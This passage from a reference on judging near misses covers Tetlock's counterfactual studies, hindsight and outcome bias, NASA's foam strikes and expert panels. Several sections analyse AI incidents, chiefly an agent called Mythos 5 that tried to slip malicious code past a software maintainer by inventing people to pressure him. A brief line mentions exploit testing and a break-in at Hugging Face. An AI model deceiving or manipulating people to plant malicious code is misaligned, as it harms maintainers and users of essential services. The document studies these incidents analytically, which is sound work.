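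Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to estimate how likely the actual, peaceful ending was on each day of the crisis, and when it became inevitable. They also asked how likely a more violent ending was on each day, and when it became impossible. The crisis had to end one way or the other, so an expert's two probabilities for any day should add up to 100%.

One group of 34 experts also had to unpack the violent endings, which means spelling out the separate ways an outcome could come about. They first divided these endings by whether the violence stayed local or spread beyond the Caribbean, and then by whether more or fewer than 100 people died. Finally, they divided the endings with more than 100 deaths into conventional and nuclear conflicts.

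Unpacking the endings made the experts less sure that peace had been inevitable. They thought violence had remained possible for longer than experts who had not unpacked the endings did. But their probabilities now added up to more than 100%. For illustration, an expert might give peace an 80% chance on a certain day, then give 15% to local fighting, 10% to a wider conventional war and 5% to a nuclear war. These add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong.

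Experts with a weak need for closure changed their minds about history the most, but they were also the easiest to persuade too far and the most likely to give inconsistent answers.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had reported the same effect in 1994 with a much simpler question. They asked Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. On average, the students put the chance of death from natural causes at 58%, but when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge how likely a description is by how much support for it comes to mind, and that a general description such as "natural causes" brings fewer cases to mind than a list does.

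A good story can even make a detailed outcome seem more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. One group put the probability that the two countries would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14% on average. Another group put the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations at 0.47% on average, more than three times as high, although this outcome also requires a suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

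Near-catastrophe claims usually describe a specific chain of events. "The boarding team opens fire, a nearby Chinese warship responds, and the fighting spreads to Taiwan" is easier to imagine than "the United States and China go to war over the ship", but it is less likely because it is only one of the ways that such a war could start. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious if a claim becomes more convincing each time somebody adds a detail.

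Unpacking also affects forecasts, which can later be checked against what happened. Tetlock ran exercises in which experts imagined different futures for Canada, including some in which Quebec left and the rest of the country broke apart (discussed by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, 2006). The exercise made their forecasts less accurate by leading them to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the country or topic made this mistake most often, perhaps because they knew enough to imagine a convincing story for each possibility. Hedgehogs dismissed the strange scenarios and made more accurate forecasts.

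Unpacking can still improve a reviewer's estimate. A total of 110% shows that some answer is wrong, but not which one. The expert may have overestimated the chances of the separate routes to war, or may have been too sure of peace because they hadn't thought of those routes. At Davis-Besse, considering only the cracked nozzles would have made an accident seem too unlikely, and adding other routes brought the estimate closer to the truth.

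A reviewer has to unpack both outcomes in the same way. If they list five ways the boarding could have led to war, they should also list five ways it could have ended peacefully. The crew might have cooperated. The search might have finished within an hour. Washington might have apologised, Beijing might have accepted compensation, or both governments might have kept the matter secret. If the reviewer judges war more likely after listing the routes to war and less likely after listing the routes to peace, much of the change comes from the listing.

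Tetlock and Lebow similarly defined good judgement as asking both kinds of question and adjusting the answers until they are consistent. In the Cuban example, the simplest adjustment is to divide every estimate by 1.1, which puts the probability of peace at about 73% and violence at about 27%. But that assumes every estimate was too high by the same proportion. An expert who thinks the nuclear estimate was the most exaggerated should reduce it by more.

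Consistent answers can still be wrong. When Tetlock proposed coherence as a minimum requirement for judging very rare events, the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that a person whose answers were inconsistent could still be a fairly good forecaster. He was right about individual cases. Someone whose estimates add up to 102% may be much closer to the truth than someone whose estimates add up to 100% but who badly misjudges China. Coherence is useful mainly because a reviewer can check it immediately, whereas nobody will ever find out whether a past incident would have caused a war.

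### When it is reasonable to reject a close call

Experts who reject a counterfactual because it conflicts with their theory aren't necessarily biased. A physicist doesn't need to examine each new design for a perpetual motion machine with an open mind. If strong evidence supports a theory of war, that evidence also counts against claims that war nearly broke out when those claims conflict with the theory.

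The survey results alone can't show whether experts' causal beliefs shaped their judgements of counterfactuals or the other way round. Experts may have rejected the counterfactual about Göring because they believed in neorealist balancing. Or they may have studied the air battle, concluded that Germany couldn't have won, and come to believe in neorealist balancing partly for that reason. Tetlock acknowledged that his data didn't show whether people with a strong or a weak need for closure were closer to the truth.

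An expert's estimate should depend on how confident they are in the theory behind it. Suppose a theory holds that nuclear-armed governments nearly always stop a clash before it becomes a war. A deadly clash has a 0.1% chance of leading to war if the theory is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. An expert who is 50% sure of the theory should put the chance of war at about 2.6%, while one who is 95% sure should put it at about 0.35%. Their estimates differ more than sevenfold, though neither expert has reasoned incorrectly.

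The expert who is 95% sure of the theory would be overconfident to answer 0.1%, because that answer leaves out the expert's own doubts. Most of the 0.35% comes from the small chance that the theory is wrong. Multiplying that 5% chance by the 5% chance of war in that case gives 0.25%. A reviewer can often correct the overconfidence by also asking, "How likely would war have been if your theory is wrong?"

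An expert can also count the same evidence for a theory twice. Suppose she believes that nuclear deterrence is reliable because the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. She then concludes that deterrence would have kept a 1962 crisis from becoming a war, and counts the crisis as another success. But the peaceful outcome was already part of her evidence for the theory, and she used the theory to judge that the crisis was safe. If the crisis had a one in three chance of ending in war, its peaceful end is much weaker evidence that deterrence is reliable.

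Some confident counterfactuals are much easier to defend because they rest on evidence about the particular case. In *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, Caplan accepts that Tetlock identified serious pitfalls but argues that some counterfactuals are still probable. For example, he thinks Lenin's followers would not have overthrown Russia's provisional government if Lenin had died early in 1917. Another party could have tried to overthrow it, but in decades of reading about the period, Caplan has not come across one that seriously considered doing so.

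This is a better argument than an appeal to a general law of revolutions, because someone could refute it by finding such a party. One weakness is that plans nobody carried out leave fewer records. A reviewer can apply the same standard to the ship example. "Great powers don't fight over merchant ships" is a general law, while "China's last three protests over a boarding were followed by talks within a week" is a checkable claim that, if true, would be evidence about how China behaves.

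Caplan also notes that incidents shocking enough to start a major war are very rare. This could mislead a reviewer in either direction. It suggests that boarding one ship was unlikely to be such an incident, which counts against the claim about the ship. But it also means that if such an incident did occur and somebody stopped it, another would probably not have caused the same war soon afterwards.

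### Double standards for evidence

A clearer sign of bias is a double standard, which means accepting evidence that supports a belief while finding fault with equally good evidence against it. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tested specialists on the Soviet Union for this. He asked them to imagine that researchers in the Kremlin archives had found new documents about a disputed question, such as whether the Communist Party might have chosen a milder path than Stalin's. Some specialists read that the documents supported a view popular among conservatives, and others read that they supported one popular among liberals.

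The specialists were more critical of the research when it contradicted their own view. They could doubt that the documents were genuine or representative, or question the researchers' motives. Hedgehogs applied the double standard more strongly than foxes did. Because the discoveries were imaginary, neither group's documents were more likely to be real, and no historical details could explain why the specialists doubted one set more.

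Part of this difference can still be reasonable. If somebody is nearly certain of a fact, a document that contradicts it is more likely to be forged or wrong than one that confirms it. Most people would check a thermometer that showed 45°C in London in January, but not one that showed 5°C.

But the surprising document should also change the expert's mind somewhat. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that Soviet leaders had ruled out invading Poland in 1981, and researchers report a document that suggests they were planning to. Suppose also that researchers would have a 30% chance of finding such a document if the plan existed, and a 3% chance of finding a forged or misleading one if it didn't. After the discovery, the expert should be about 47% sure that the leaders had ruled out an invasion.

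The expert can therefore reasonably think the document has a nearly even chance of being misleading, but she can't also remain 90% sure of her original view. To stay that confident, she would have to believe that misleading documents turn up as often as genuine ones, in which case she should be just as unimpressed by documents that support her view.

Archived minutes of a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981 record Soviet leaders opposing the use of troops in Poland, three days before the Polish government imposed martial law. Someone who had long claimed that the Soviets had come within days of invading should have become less confident after reading them. That person could reply that the minutes show only the leaders' position on that day, and that they might have invaded if martial law had failed. But this reply changes both the date of the close call and the condition that would have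 led to an invasion, so it needs its own evidence.

Such discoveries can also test experts more fairly if the experts make predictions beforehand. *Predicting The Past* (2026) discusses "retrodiction", which means making predictions about the past, and tournaments in which people compete at it. Experts state how likely an unverified claim about the past is to be true, and new evidence then shows who was right. If believers in a theory predict new archive finds better than its critics do, some of their confidence in rejecting close calls is justified.

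For the ship, experts could estimate how likely an inspector general is to find that a commander had already approved the boarding. They should do this before any findings appear, because afterwards the answer will seem obvious to almost everyone. But this would mostly test their understanding of the American military, not of Beijing.

### What this could mean for AI incidents

No published study appears to have run these experiments on AI experts, so applying the results to people who review AI incidents is an inference. Tetlock's experts mostly judged famous events that historians had argued about for decades. AI incidents are recent and often technical, so people who study them may change their minds more easily than Tetlock's experts. But many of them have taken public positions on how dangerous AI is, which could make them more reluctant.

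The closest evidence comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock. They had 11 people who were concerned about existential catastrophe from AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss their reasons over about eight weeks. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was about 20% in the concerned group and about 0.1% in the sceptical group, and neither had moved much. This shows that well-informed people can discuss AI risk for weeks and still differ by a factor of 200. However, the study was about the future, not past incidents, and 22 people chosen because they disagreed can't represent a whole field.

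People's general views about AI don't determine how they judge a particular incident. Someone who expects future systems to be extremely dangerous may think today's agents couldn't do much lasting damage, and someone who considers human extinction far-fetched may worry a great deal about malicious code. Still, general expectations could easily affect what people assume about the steps that nobody can measure.

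Suppose two reviewers consider the Mythos 5 agent's failed attempt to get malicious code past a software project's maintainer. Each estimates the chance that the attempt would have led to a catastrophe, which here means that essential services such as hospitals or power stations fail in several countries. The numbers are invented to show how the reviewers could disagree.

| Step | Low-expectation reviewer | High-expectation reviewer | Difference |
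|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer approves the code | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 times |
| The code spreads widely before anyone notices | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 times |
| The damage becomes a catastrophe | 0.005 | 0.1 | 20 times |
| All three happen | 0.000025 (1 in 40,000) | 0.009 (about 1 in 110) | 360 times |

The reviewers might accept every fact in the AI Security Institute's report and still describe the incident very differently, because they could select different true statements. The low-expectation reviewer could point out that the barrier held, that the institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and that other people inspect widely used software. The high-expectation reviewer could reply that one volunteer had stood between an agent and the project's code, that the agent had invented people to put pressure on the volunteer, and that developers can run many such agents at once.

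As in Tetlock's studies, the reviewers disagree most about the last step, which has the least evidence. An experiment with other maintainers might bring the two estimates for approval together, but even if the reviewers agreed completely on approval, they would still differ by a factor of 60.

Either reviewer could also use the incident to defend a failed forecast. If the high-expectation reviewer had predicted in 2025 that an AI agent would cause a disaster by mid-2026, she could say that she was almost right and that only the maintainer's refusal prevented it. If the low-expectation reviewer had predicted that no agent would attack real outsiders unless somebody told it to, he could also say that he was almost right, and blame the error in the institute's instructions. His claim can be partly checked, and the evidence counts against it, because the error didn't fully explain the agents'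 behaviour.

Imagining disasters could also affect the two groups differently. People who worry about AI catastrophe have often spent years thinking of ways it could happen, much like the experts who unpacked the Cuban missile crisis. If that practice raises their estimates, they may overestimate how likely an incident was to end in disaster. But they may also notice a real route to disaster that others have never considered. Sceptics have usually spent less time on such scenarios, so they are less likely to overestimate the danger but more likely to miss a real one.

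A researcher could adapt the archive experiment to test whether AI experts apply a double standard. Half the experts would read an imaginary investigation which concluded that the maintainer had been about to approve the code. The other half would read one with the same methods and amount of evidence, which concluded that the maintainer had been suspicious from the start. Everyone would rate the quality of the investigation they read. If concerned experts praised the methods only when the investigation found a large danger, and sceptics only when it found a small one, both groups would be judging the methods by the conclusion.

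A reviewer can put a similar question to a single expert without running an experiment. Before anyone interviews the maintainer, the expert writes down which answers would raise or lower the estimate, and by how much. For example, the low-expectation reviewer might agree to raise his figure for approval from 0.05 to 0.2 if the maintainer had already accepted one of the agent's other changes. If he then learns that the maintainer had, but says it makes no difference because somebody else would have caught the code, he has switched to a different argument. He may be right that somebody else would have caught it, but he should have included that in the second step from the beginning, and he should still raise his figure for approval.

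## How a harmless outcome changes the judgement of danger

Even a reviewer with no theory to defend can misjudge an incident because they know it ended harmlessly. The good ending can make careless decisions look sound and a serious danger look small. But some harmless incidents make people overestimate the danger, especially when a disaster seemed very close.

### Near misses that look like successes

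In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, the management researchers Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. In one version of the story the manager's mission succeeded, in another it escaped failure only by chance, and in a third it failed. The lucky manager's ratings were about as high as the successful manager's, and significantly different from those of the manager whose mission failed.

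If the second and third missions differed only by luck, the second manager showed no better judgement than the third. Dillon and Tinsley argued that organisations lose a chance to learn when nobody holds such managers accountable. Doing so needs care, because people who expect punishment may stop reporting near misses. But a reviewer can criticise a decision without recommending a penalty for whoever made it.

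Dillon and Tinsley then tested what people do after hearing about a near miss. In one experiment, participants decided each day how to operate a simulated Mars rover, and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across the experiments, people told about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option.

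This choice could be reasonable, because if several rovers have survived dust storms, the storms may be less dangerous than the engineers thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their results suggested that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculated that the feeling comes from association, while the estimate comes from applying rules.

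A reviewer could therefore write down a sensible probability and still not act on it. Someone who estimates that an incident had a 5% chance of killing a hundred people, then recommends no changes because "the system coped", may have made this mistake. It helps to ask what the same reviewer would recommend for a hazard that carried the same risk but had never caused an incident.

### One event, two descriptions

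A near miss doesn't always reassure people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied when it does, using scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and an oil rig in a storm's path. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions.

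The researchers call this a "resilient" near miss, because people take it as a sign that the system can cope. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people see a disaster that almost happened. People can often read the same event either way. Dillon's *Close encounters* gives the example of a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. Residents may conclude that hurricanes are a serious threat or that they needn't worry about them.

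People are more likely to take precautions when they hear what harm an event almost caused than when they hear only that everyone was safe. But *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American workplace health association AIHA, says people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. According to its account of the research, people who hear about the harm that almost happened are about as cautious as people who hear of no near miss at all. If so, the more alarming description mainly cancels the false reassurance.

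Experience with risk doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that, in research on flood insurance and hurricane evacuation, both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

A reviewer could easily choose one description of the incident with the Chinese ship without noticing the choice. "Officials caught a false report before anyone boarded the ship" sounds reassuring and "A false report got as far as an armed team preparing to board" sounds alarming, but both are accurate if CNN's sources are right. A reviewer can write both sentences and check whether each would lead to the same recommendations.

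However, these experiments may not apply fully to Austin or to the AI Security Institute's test. Tinsley and colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance and excluded last-minute rescues, but at Austin the FedEx crew climbed away, and in the Institute's test a maintainer refused the malicious code. The evidence is also limited because many of the experiments used hypothetical scenarios and the same few researchers carried out most of them.

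Evidence from real storms is less clear. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, where many people had evacuated, and hit North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether this false alarm made people ignore warnings about Hurricane Fran later that year. They found no such effect, and the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions, as Dillon acknowledges. Evacuating unnecessarily is different from staying home and being lucky, so their study doesn't refute the experiments. But it suggests that one harmless storm may matter less in real life than in a questionnaire.

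### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

The ratings of the lucky manager are an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision or a danger by how things turned out rather than by what was known and likely beforehand. Suppose two surgeons recommend the same operation to similar patients, and each patient has an 8% chance of dying. One patient lives and the other dies. The two decisions were equally good, but people tend to give a higher rating to the surgeon whose patient lived.

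Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in 1988 with descriptions of medical decisions. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, who each judged decisions with good outcomes and decisions with bad ones. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people and showed good and bad outcomes to different groups, so that participants couldn't compare the two. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, part of a database of replications, lists the result as a success.

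An outcome can still be useful evidence when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a surgeon's patients keep dying during a routine operation, the surgeon may be missing something. But once the reviewer knows the odds and the information available at the time, one death or survival adds very little evidence.

Hindsight bias differs from outcome bias in that it makes an outcome seem more probable after people learn that it occurred. A reviewer with outcome bias might agree that the ship's boarding had a 50% chance of going ahead, but excuse the planners because it didn't. A reviewer with hindsight bias would say that officials were always likely to catch the error.

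Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments included one about a little-known conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. As the essay *Hindsight bias* describes, five groups of students read the same background and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four of the groups had each read that a different outcome was the true one, and the fifth had not read how the conflict ended. Students tended to give a higher probability to whichever outcome they believed had happened.

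In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, but the bias remained. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated this experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 73% of people who know the outcome would rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it does. This fairly large effect suggests that reviewers can't remove the bias just by deciding to ignore the outcome.

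FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two other failed attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between the groups, and Seda and colleagues (2025) wrote that their results suggest low replicability. The two studies have similar designs and both examined symptoms of depression, so they may not be independent. A non-significant result can also mean that a study was too small. The evidence as a whole still supports hindsight bias, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that the bias distorts every estimate by the same amount.

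Chen and colleagues also tested whether the bias affects predictions. They repeated an experiment in which people read about the first result of a scientific study and judged how likely later trials were to give the same result. People who learned that the result had occurred were more confident that it would recur than people who only imagined it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with 608 participants. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that a barrier held may become too confident that it will hold again.

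Part of hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023), people who learned facts about some objects remembered their earlier guesses as more accurate than they were, but also made better estimates for new objects. Finding out how an incident ended can similarly teach a reviewer something true, for example that the military rechecks some reports before acting on them. But the reviewer would be wrong to assume that people knew this beforehand, or that the recheck was certain to happen.

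The documents a reviewer reads can contain the same bias. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have found it in Wikipedia articles, and people who write incident reports usually know the outcome. Messages and logs from before the outcome are therefore a better guide to how dangerous the situation looked at the time.

### Danger that looks close

People also judge probability by how near a disaster seemed to be. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen calls this the proximity heuristic. In some of his experiments, people rated death as more probable after a near-accident than after an actual accident. They also thought near-accidents predicted future disasters at least as well as actual accidents did, although near-accidents are less serious and more frequent.

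When two objects pass close to each other, people can overestimate how likely a catastrophe was. Suppose a landing airliner passes 20 metres from a drone. Suppose also that the drone would hit the aircraft in 1 of 100 similar encounters with slightly different flight paths, and that 1 in 1,000 such collisions would cause a crash. The chance of a crash was then 1 in 100,000.

That night, a mechanic finds that another airliner has flown 50 times with a bolt missing from its tail. On each flight, the tail had a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing, and half of such failures would cause a crash, so the chance of a crash over the 50 flights was about 1 in 200. With these invented numbers, the missing bolt was 500 times as dangerous as the drone, although the drone looks much more dramatic on video.

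Teigen and Kanten (2015), in *A magnitude effect in judgments of subjective closeness*, found that people describe a very severe event as closer than a less severe one, whether they are judging distance in space, in time or from what actually happened. People may therefore describe the ship incident as close to war partly because war would be so terrible. A reviewer should estimate how likely the outcome was before considering how bad it would have been.

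Hong, Longoni and Morwitz (2023), in *Proximity bias*, reported that the effect of physical distance on probability judgements depends on whether the outcome is good or bad.

Teigen's results seem to conflict with the finding that near misses make people feel safer. They could both be right if people respond to whatever part of an incident is easiest to picture. A video of a drone beside a wing makes people picture a crash, while a sentence about a rover that survived a storm makes them picture it surviving. This explanation fits the difference between vulnerable and resilient near misses, but the experiments described here did not test it directly. A reviewer therefore can't correct for a harmless ending by always raising or always lowering the estimate.

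### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat protection on the left wing, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003).

Foam had been hitting shuttles for more than 20 years. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle. But debris damaged *Columbia* on its first flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles.

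The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that with each safe landing, engineers and managers increasingly saw the loss of foam as inevitable, and as either unlikely to threaten safety or an acceptable risk. They began to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem and called them "in-family", meaning a problem that NASA had seen before and believed it understood.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the booster rockets of the shuttle *Atlantis*. It came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near one of the points where the shuttle was attached to the fuel tank. NASA had recorded every earlier foam loss it knew about from this ramp as an anomaly that staff had to resolve before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s last.

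At a review before the first of the two flights, a manager presented slides arguing that the tank was safe, partly because foam had not caused "safety of flight" damage to a shuttle in 112 flights. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if all 112 flights had carried the same risk, it would not rule out a 2.7% chance of disaster per flight, or about one in 37.

Flights that lost foam from the bipod ramp are a better comparison. The board eventually counted six before *Columbia*'s last flight, and all of them landed safely. By the same 95% standard, six safe landings can't rule out a chance of disaster as high as 39% on the next such flight. This calculation treats the six as alike, although the pieces of foam varied greatly in size. NASA knew about only four of them at the time, because nobody had noticed the other two in the photographs.

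NASA's safety office estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area again. Its calculation left out three known foam losses and included the ramp on the right, where nobody had ever seen foam come off. The board put the rate of foam loss at about 10% of flights. At 1% per flight, the chance of at least one more foam loss in the next two flights would have been about 2%, compared with 19% at the board's rate.

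Managers knew during the flight that foam had hit *Columbia*, but declined to request images of the damage from orbit. They also had a schedule to keep for the International Space Station, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought had influenced the earlier decision to continue flying. The board's report compares this history with the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and describes both as a "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept a departure from the rules because nothing terrible has followed from it. The board held that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

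The board knew that *Columbia* had been destroyed, so hindsight may have made the earlier warnings seem clearer than they were in 2002. But its main criticisms don't depend on the accident. Anyone could have checked the safety office's calculation before the launch, or noticed that the tank kept breaking a design rule.

OpenAI's staff also continued the ExploitGym tests after warnings in the summer of 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, they had only a few weeks to get used to the warnings, and they repaired the weaknesses they had found.

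### When a held barrier is evidence of safety

A harmless outcome can also result from a barrier built to stop accidents, rather than from luck. When a barrier stops an accident, that is some evidence that it is effective. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* recommends that the nuclear industry study engineering and organisational successes as well as failures, partly because severe reactor accidents are rare.

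A shuttle flight in 1988 shows why a reviewer has to find out what prevented the harm. Debris left 707 marks on *Atlantis* and knocked off a whole tile, exposing the shuttle's skin to the heat of re-entry. The tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through. The safe landing was therefore not evidence that a shuttle could safely lose a tile somewhere else.

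The best test is whether the same protection would probably be there if the incident happened again at another time or place. The following table applies this test to incidents from earlier in this reference.

| Incident | What prevented the worse outcome | Did anyone intend it as protection? | Would it help next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlantis*, 1988 | An antenna plate under the missing tile | No | Only if the same tile came off |
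| Davis-Besse, 2002 | The steel lining of the reactor lid | Against corrosion, but not to hold the pressure alone | Perhaps not, if the cavity were larger |
| Belfast, 2017 | Clear, level ground past the runway | Only partly | At Belfast, but not at every airport |
| Austin, 2023 | The co-pilot saw the other jet and the crew climbed | The climb was a trained response, but seeing the jet in fog was partly luck | Only if the crew saw the jet in time |
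| Malicious code, 2026 | The maintainer refused it | Yes, if the project required review | Often, but the reviewer could be tired or deceived |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Officials re-examined the report | Unknown | Yes, if the rules required a second look |

Knowing whether a barrier was planned isn't enough to tell whether it is dependable. The ground at Belfast will be just as flat next year, so it is dependable there even if nobody planned it as a barrier. A carefully designed barrier sometimes holds only because conditions are unusually easy that day.

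The reason a barrier held also matters. The maintainer's refusal is evidence that the project's review can detect malicious code if the maintainer refused the code because it looked malicious, but it is almost no evidence of this if the maintainer was too busy to accept any changes that week.

Even a well-designed barrier that held for the right reason has passed only one test. The more often a poor barrier would also have held, the less that result should raise a reviewer's confidence. A lock that stops a child might not stop a burglar, so a reviewer should also record how hard the incident tested the barrier.

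## Collecting expert judgements and writing the finding

A reviewer working alone relies on one theory of how wars or accidents start, and usually knows that the incident ended well. A panel can reduce both problems if its members disagree about causes and give their estimates before hearing anyone else's. The procedure below takes most of its steps from structured expert elicitation, which refers to methods for collecting numerical judgements when good data are missing.

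1. Choose members with opposed views of what causes the catastrophe.
2. Record each member's general expectations before they see the file.
3. Agree on the causal chain, the outcome and the moment at which the estimate starts.
4. Have each member judge every step of the chain separately and in private.
5. Ask how likely the catastrophe was and, in another session, how likely its avoidance was. Check that the answers add up to one.
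6. Where possible, give some assessors a file that leaves out how the incident ended.
7. Exchange reasons, then have everyone judge again in private.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on near misses, but there is evidence for several of the steps from other fields.

### Choosing and instructing the members

A panel with only one optimist and one pessimist can miss important disagreements. For *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China and found that dividing them into hawks and doves was too crude. They instead sorted opinions by two questions, how aggressive China's intentions are and how strong its capabilities are, which gave four schools of thought. For the Chinese ship, the panel's chair could ask candidates whether clashes at sea tend to spread and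 whether military checks usually catch false reports, then invite someone for each combination of answers.

Scoblic and colleagues also put numbers on each school's beliefs and estimated how a different past would change its forecasts. They estimated that the school most worried about China would see a 39% chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years. If Taiwan had prepared its defences better, that figure would have fallen only to 32%, even though this school includes the keenest supporters of Taiwanese military spending. The numbers come from a pilot project and rest on the three researchers' reading of what each school thinks, so they can't show what would really have happened. The organisers of a panel can ask its members directly.

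The general expectations in step 2 should be specific enough to compare with later answers. A member might be asked, "Out of 100 armed boardings of Chinese merchant ships, in how many would someone be shot?" If she answers 5, then gives a 40% chance that someone would have been shot in this case, she should be able to point to something in the file that made this boarding eight times as dangerous, such as the boarding team's expectation of finding nuclear components. Scoblic and colleagues argue that the more explicitly people state their causal claims beforehand, the harder they find it to explain away awkward facts later.

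The chair's instructions can also affect how critically people look at an incident. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) describes three studies in which subtle messages about accountability, the project's importance and the need to avoid risk made business students and NASA staff examine near misses more critically. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (Dillon and colleagues, 2016) examines reports of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions. The reports covered 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). People reported more near misses when NASA had a stronger safety climate and when the project's stakes were higher. Laboratory experiments confirmed that each factor helped people tell a near miss from a success.

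The NASA records measure how often people reported near misses, not how accurately they judged the danger. The chair should therefore use only some of these messages. It makes sense to tell members that the review matters and that they will have to explain their reasoning. But urging them to avoid risk could raise their estimates, and caution belongs in the later decision about what to repair.

### Judging each step in private

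The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a convenient model for steps 4 and 7. Each expert gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used the protocol to judge whether scientific findings would replicate. It cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average, so a chair has little reason to defer to the expert who sounds most confident.

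Panel members should judge each step separately because two people can give the same overall figure for opposite reasons. One may think the boarding was almost certain to happen but unlikely to lead to catastrophe, and the other that it was unlikely to happen but likely to lead to catastrophe if it did. The panel couldn't see this disagreement from the overall figures alone.

Privacy protects junior members and those with unpopular views. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to choose emerging issues in biological engineering. It kept scores anonymous in both rounds and didn't seek a consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort anyone's judgement.

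For a rare catastrophe, it is hard to check meaningfully that the two answers in step 5 add up to one. If both questions are on the same form, a member who writes 0.001 for war will subtract and write 0.999 for peace. The questions therefore belong in separate sessions, each starting with a list of the ways the outcome being judged could have come about.

Small errors matter a great deal when the probability of war is very low. Suppose a member gives peace a probability of 0.99 on Monday and war a probability of 0.03 on Thursday. These add up to 1.02, which is nearly right. The member could correct the total by reducing war to 0.01 or peace to 0.97, but the chance of war is three times higher in the second case. Checking that probabilities add up to 1 works better on steps with moderate probabilities. Someone who gives 0.6 to the boarding going ahead and 0.7 to its cancellation hasn't yet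 settled on a view, and the chair can ask why.

### Withholding the outcome

People can't ignore a known outcome just by trying, so the surest protection is not to tell assessors how the incident ended. For the ship, the file could stop while the boarding team is preparing, before the officials take their second look. Someone who won't be judging should compile the file, because a date or a later memo can reveal the outcome. Mixing in files from incidents that ended badly also helps, so assessors can't assume that every incident ended well.

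Withholding the outcome from assessors is often impractical for the incidents people argue about most. Many specialists will have read about the ship. The chair could disguise the countries, but an assessor who doesn't know that the ship was Chinese can't judge how China would have responded. Everyone also knows that no war followed. Withholding the outcome is therefore most useful for judging the early steps, such as whether a software maintainer would approve malicious code from an AI agent.

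If five assessors who don't know the outcome put the probability of approval at 0.3 on average, and five who know it put it at 0.1, hindsight may explain the difference, but with so few people, random variation may also explain it. The panel should report both figures instead of treating the first as the correct one.

### Exchanging reasons and judging again

Discussion works best in small groups. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a study of the spread of an oyster parasite. The organisers divided 18 experts into two groups because they believed that discussion is most efficient with fewer than ten people. They tried to preserve the range of views in each group. A facilitator then showed each group its own anonymous answers to each question and asked about the differences.

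Some differences between estimates disappear once people learn they understood the question differently. One member of a panel on the ship might take "preparing to board" to mean that a commander had approved the operation, and another that a team was on standby. They could give 0.8 and 0.3 for the boarding while agreeing about everything in the file.

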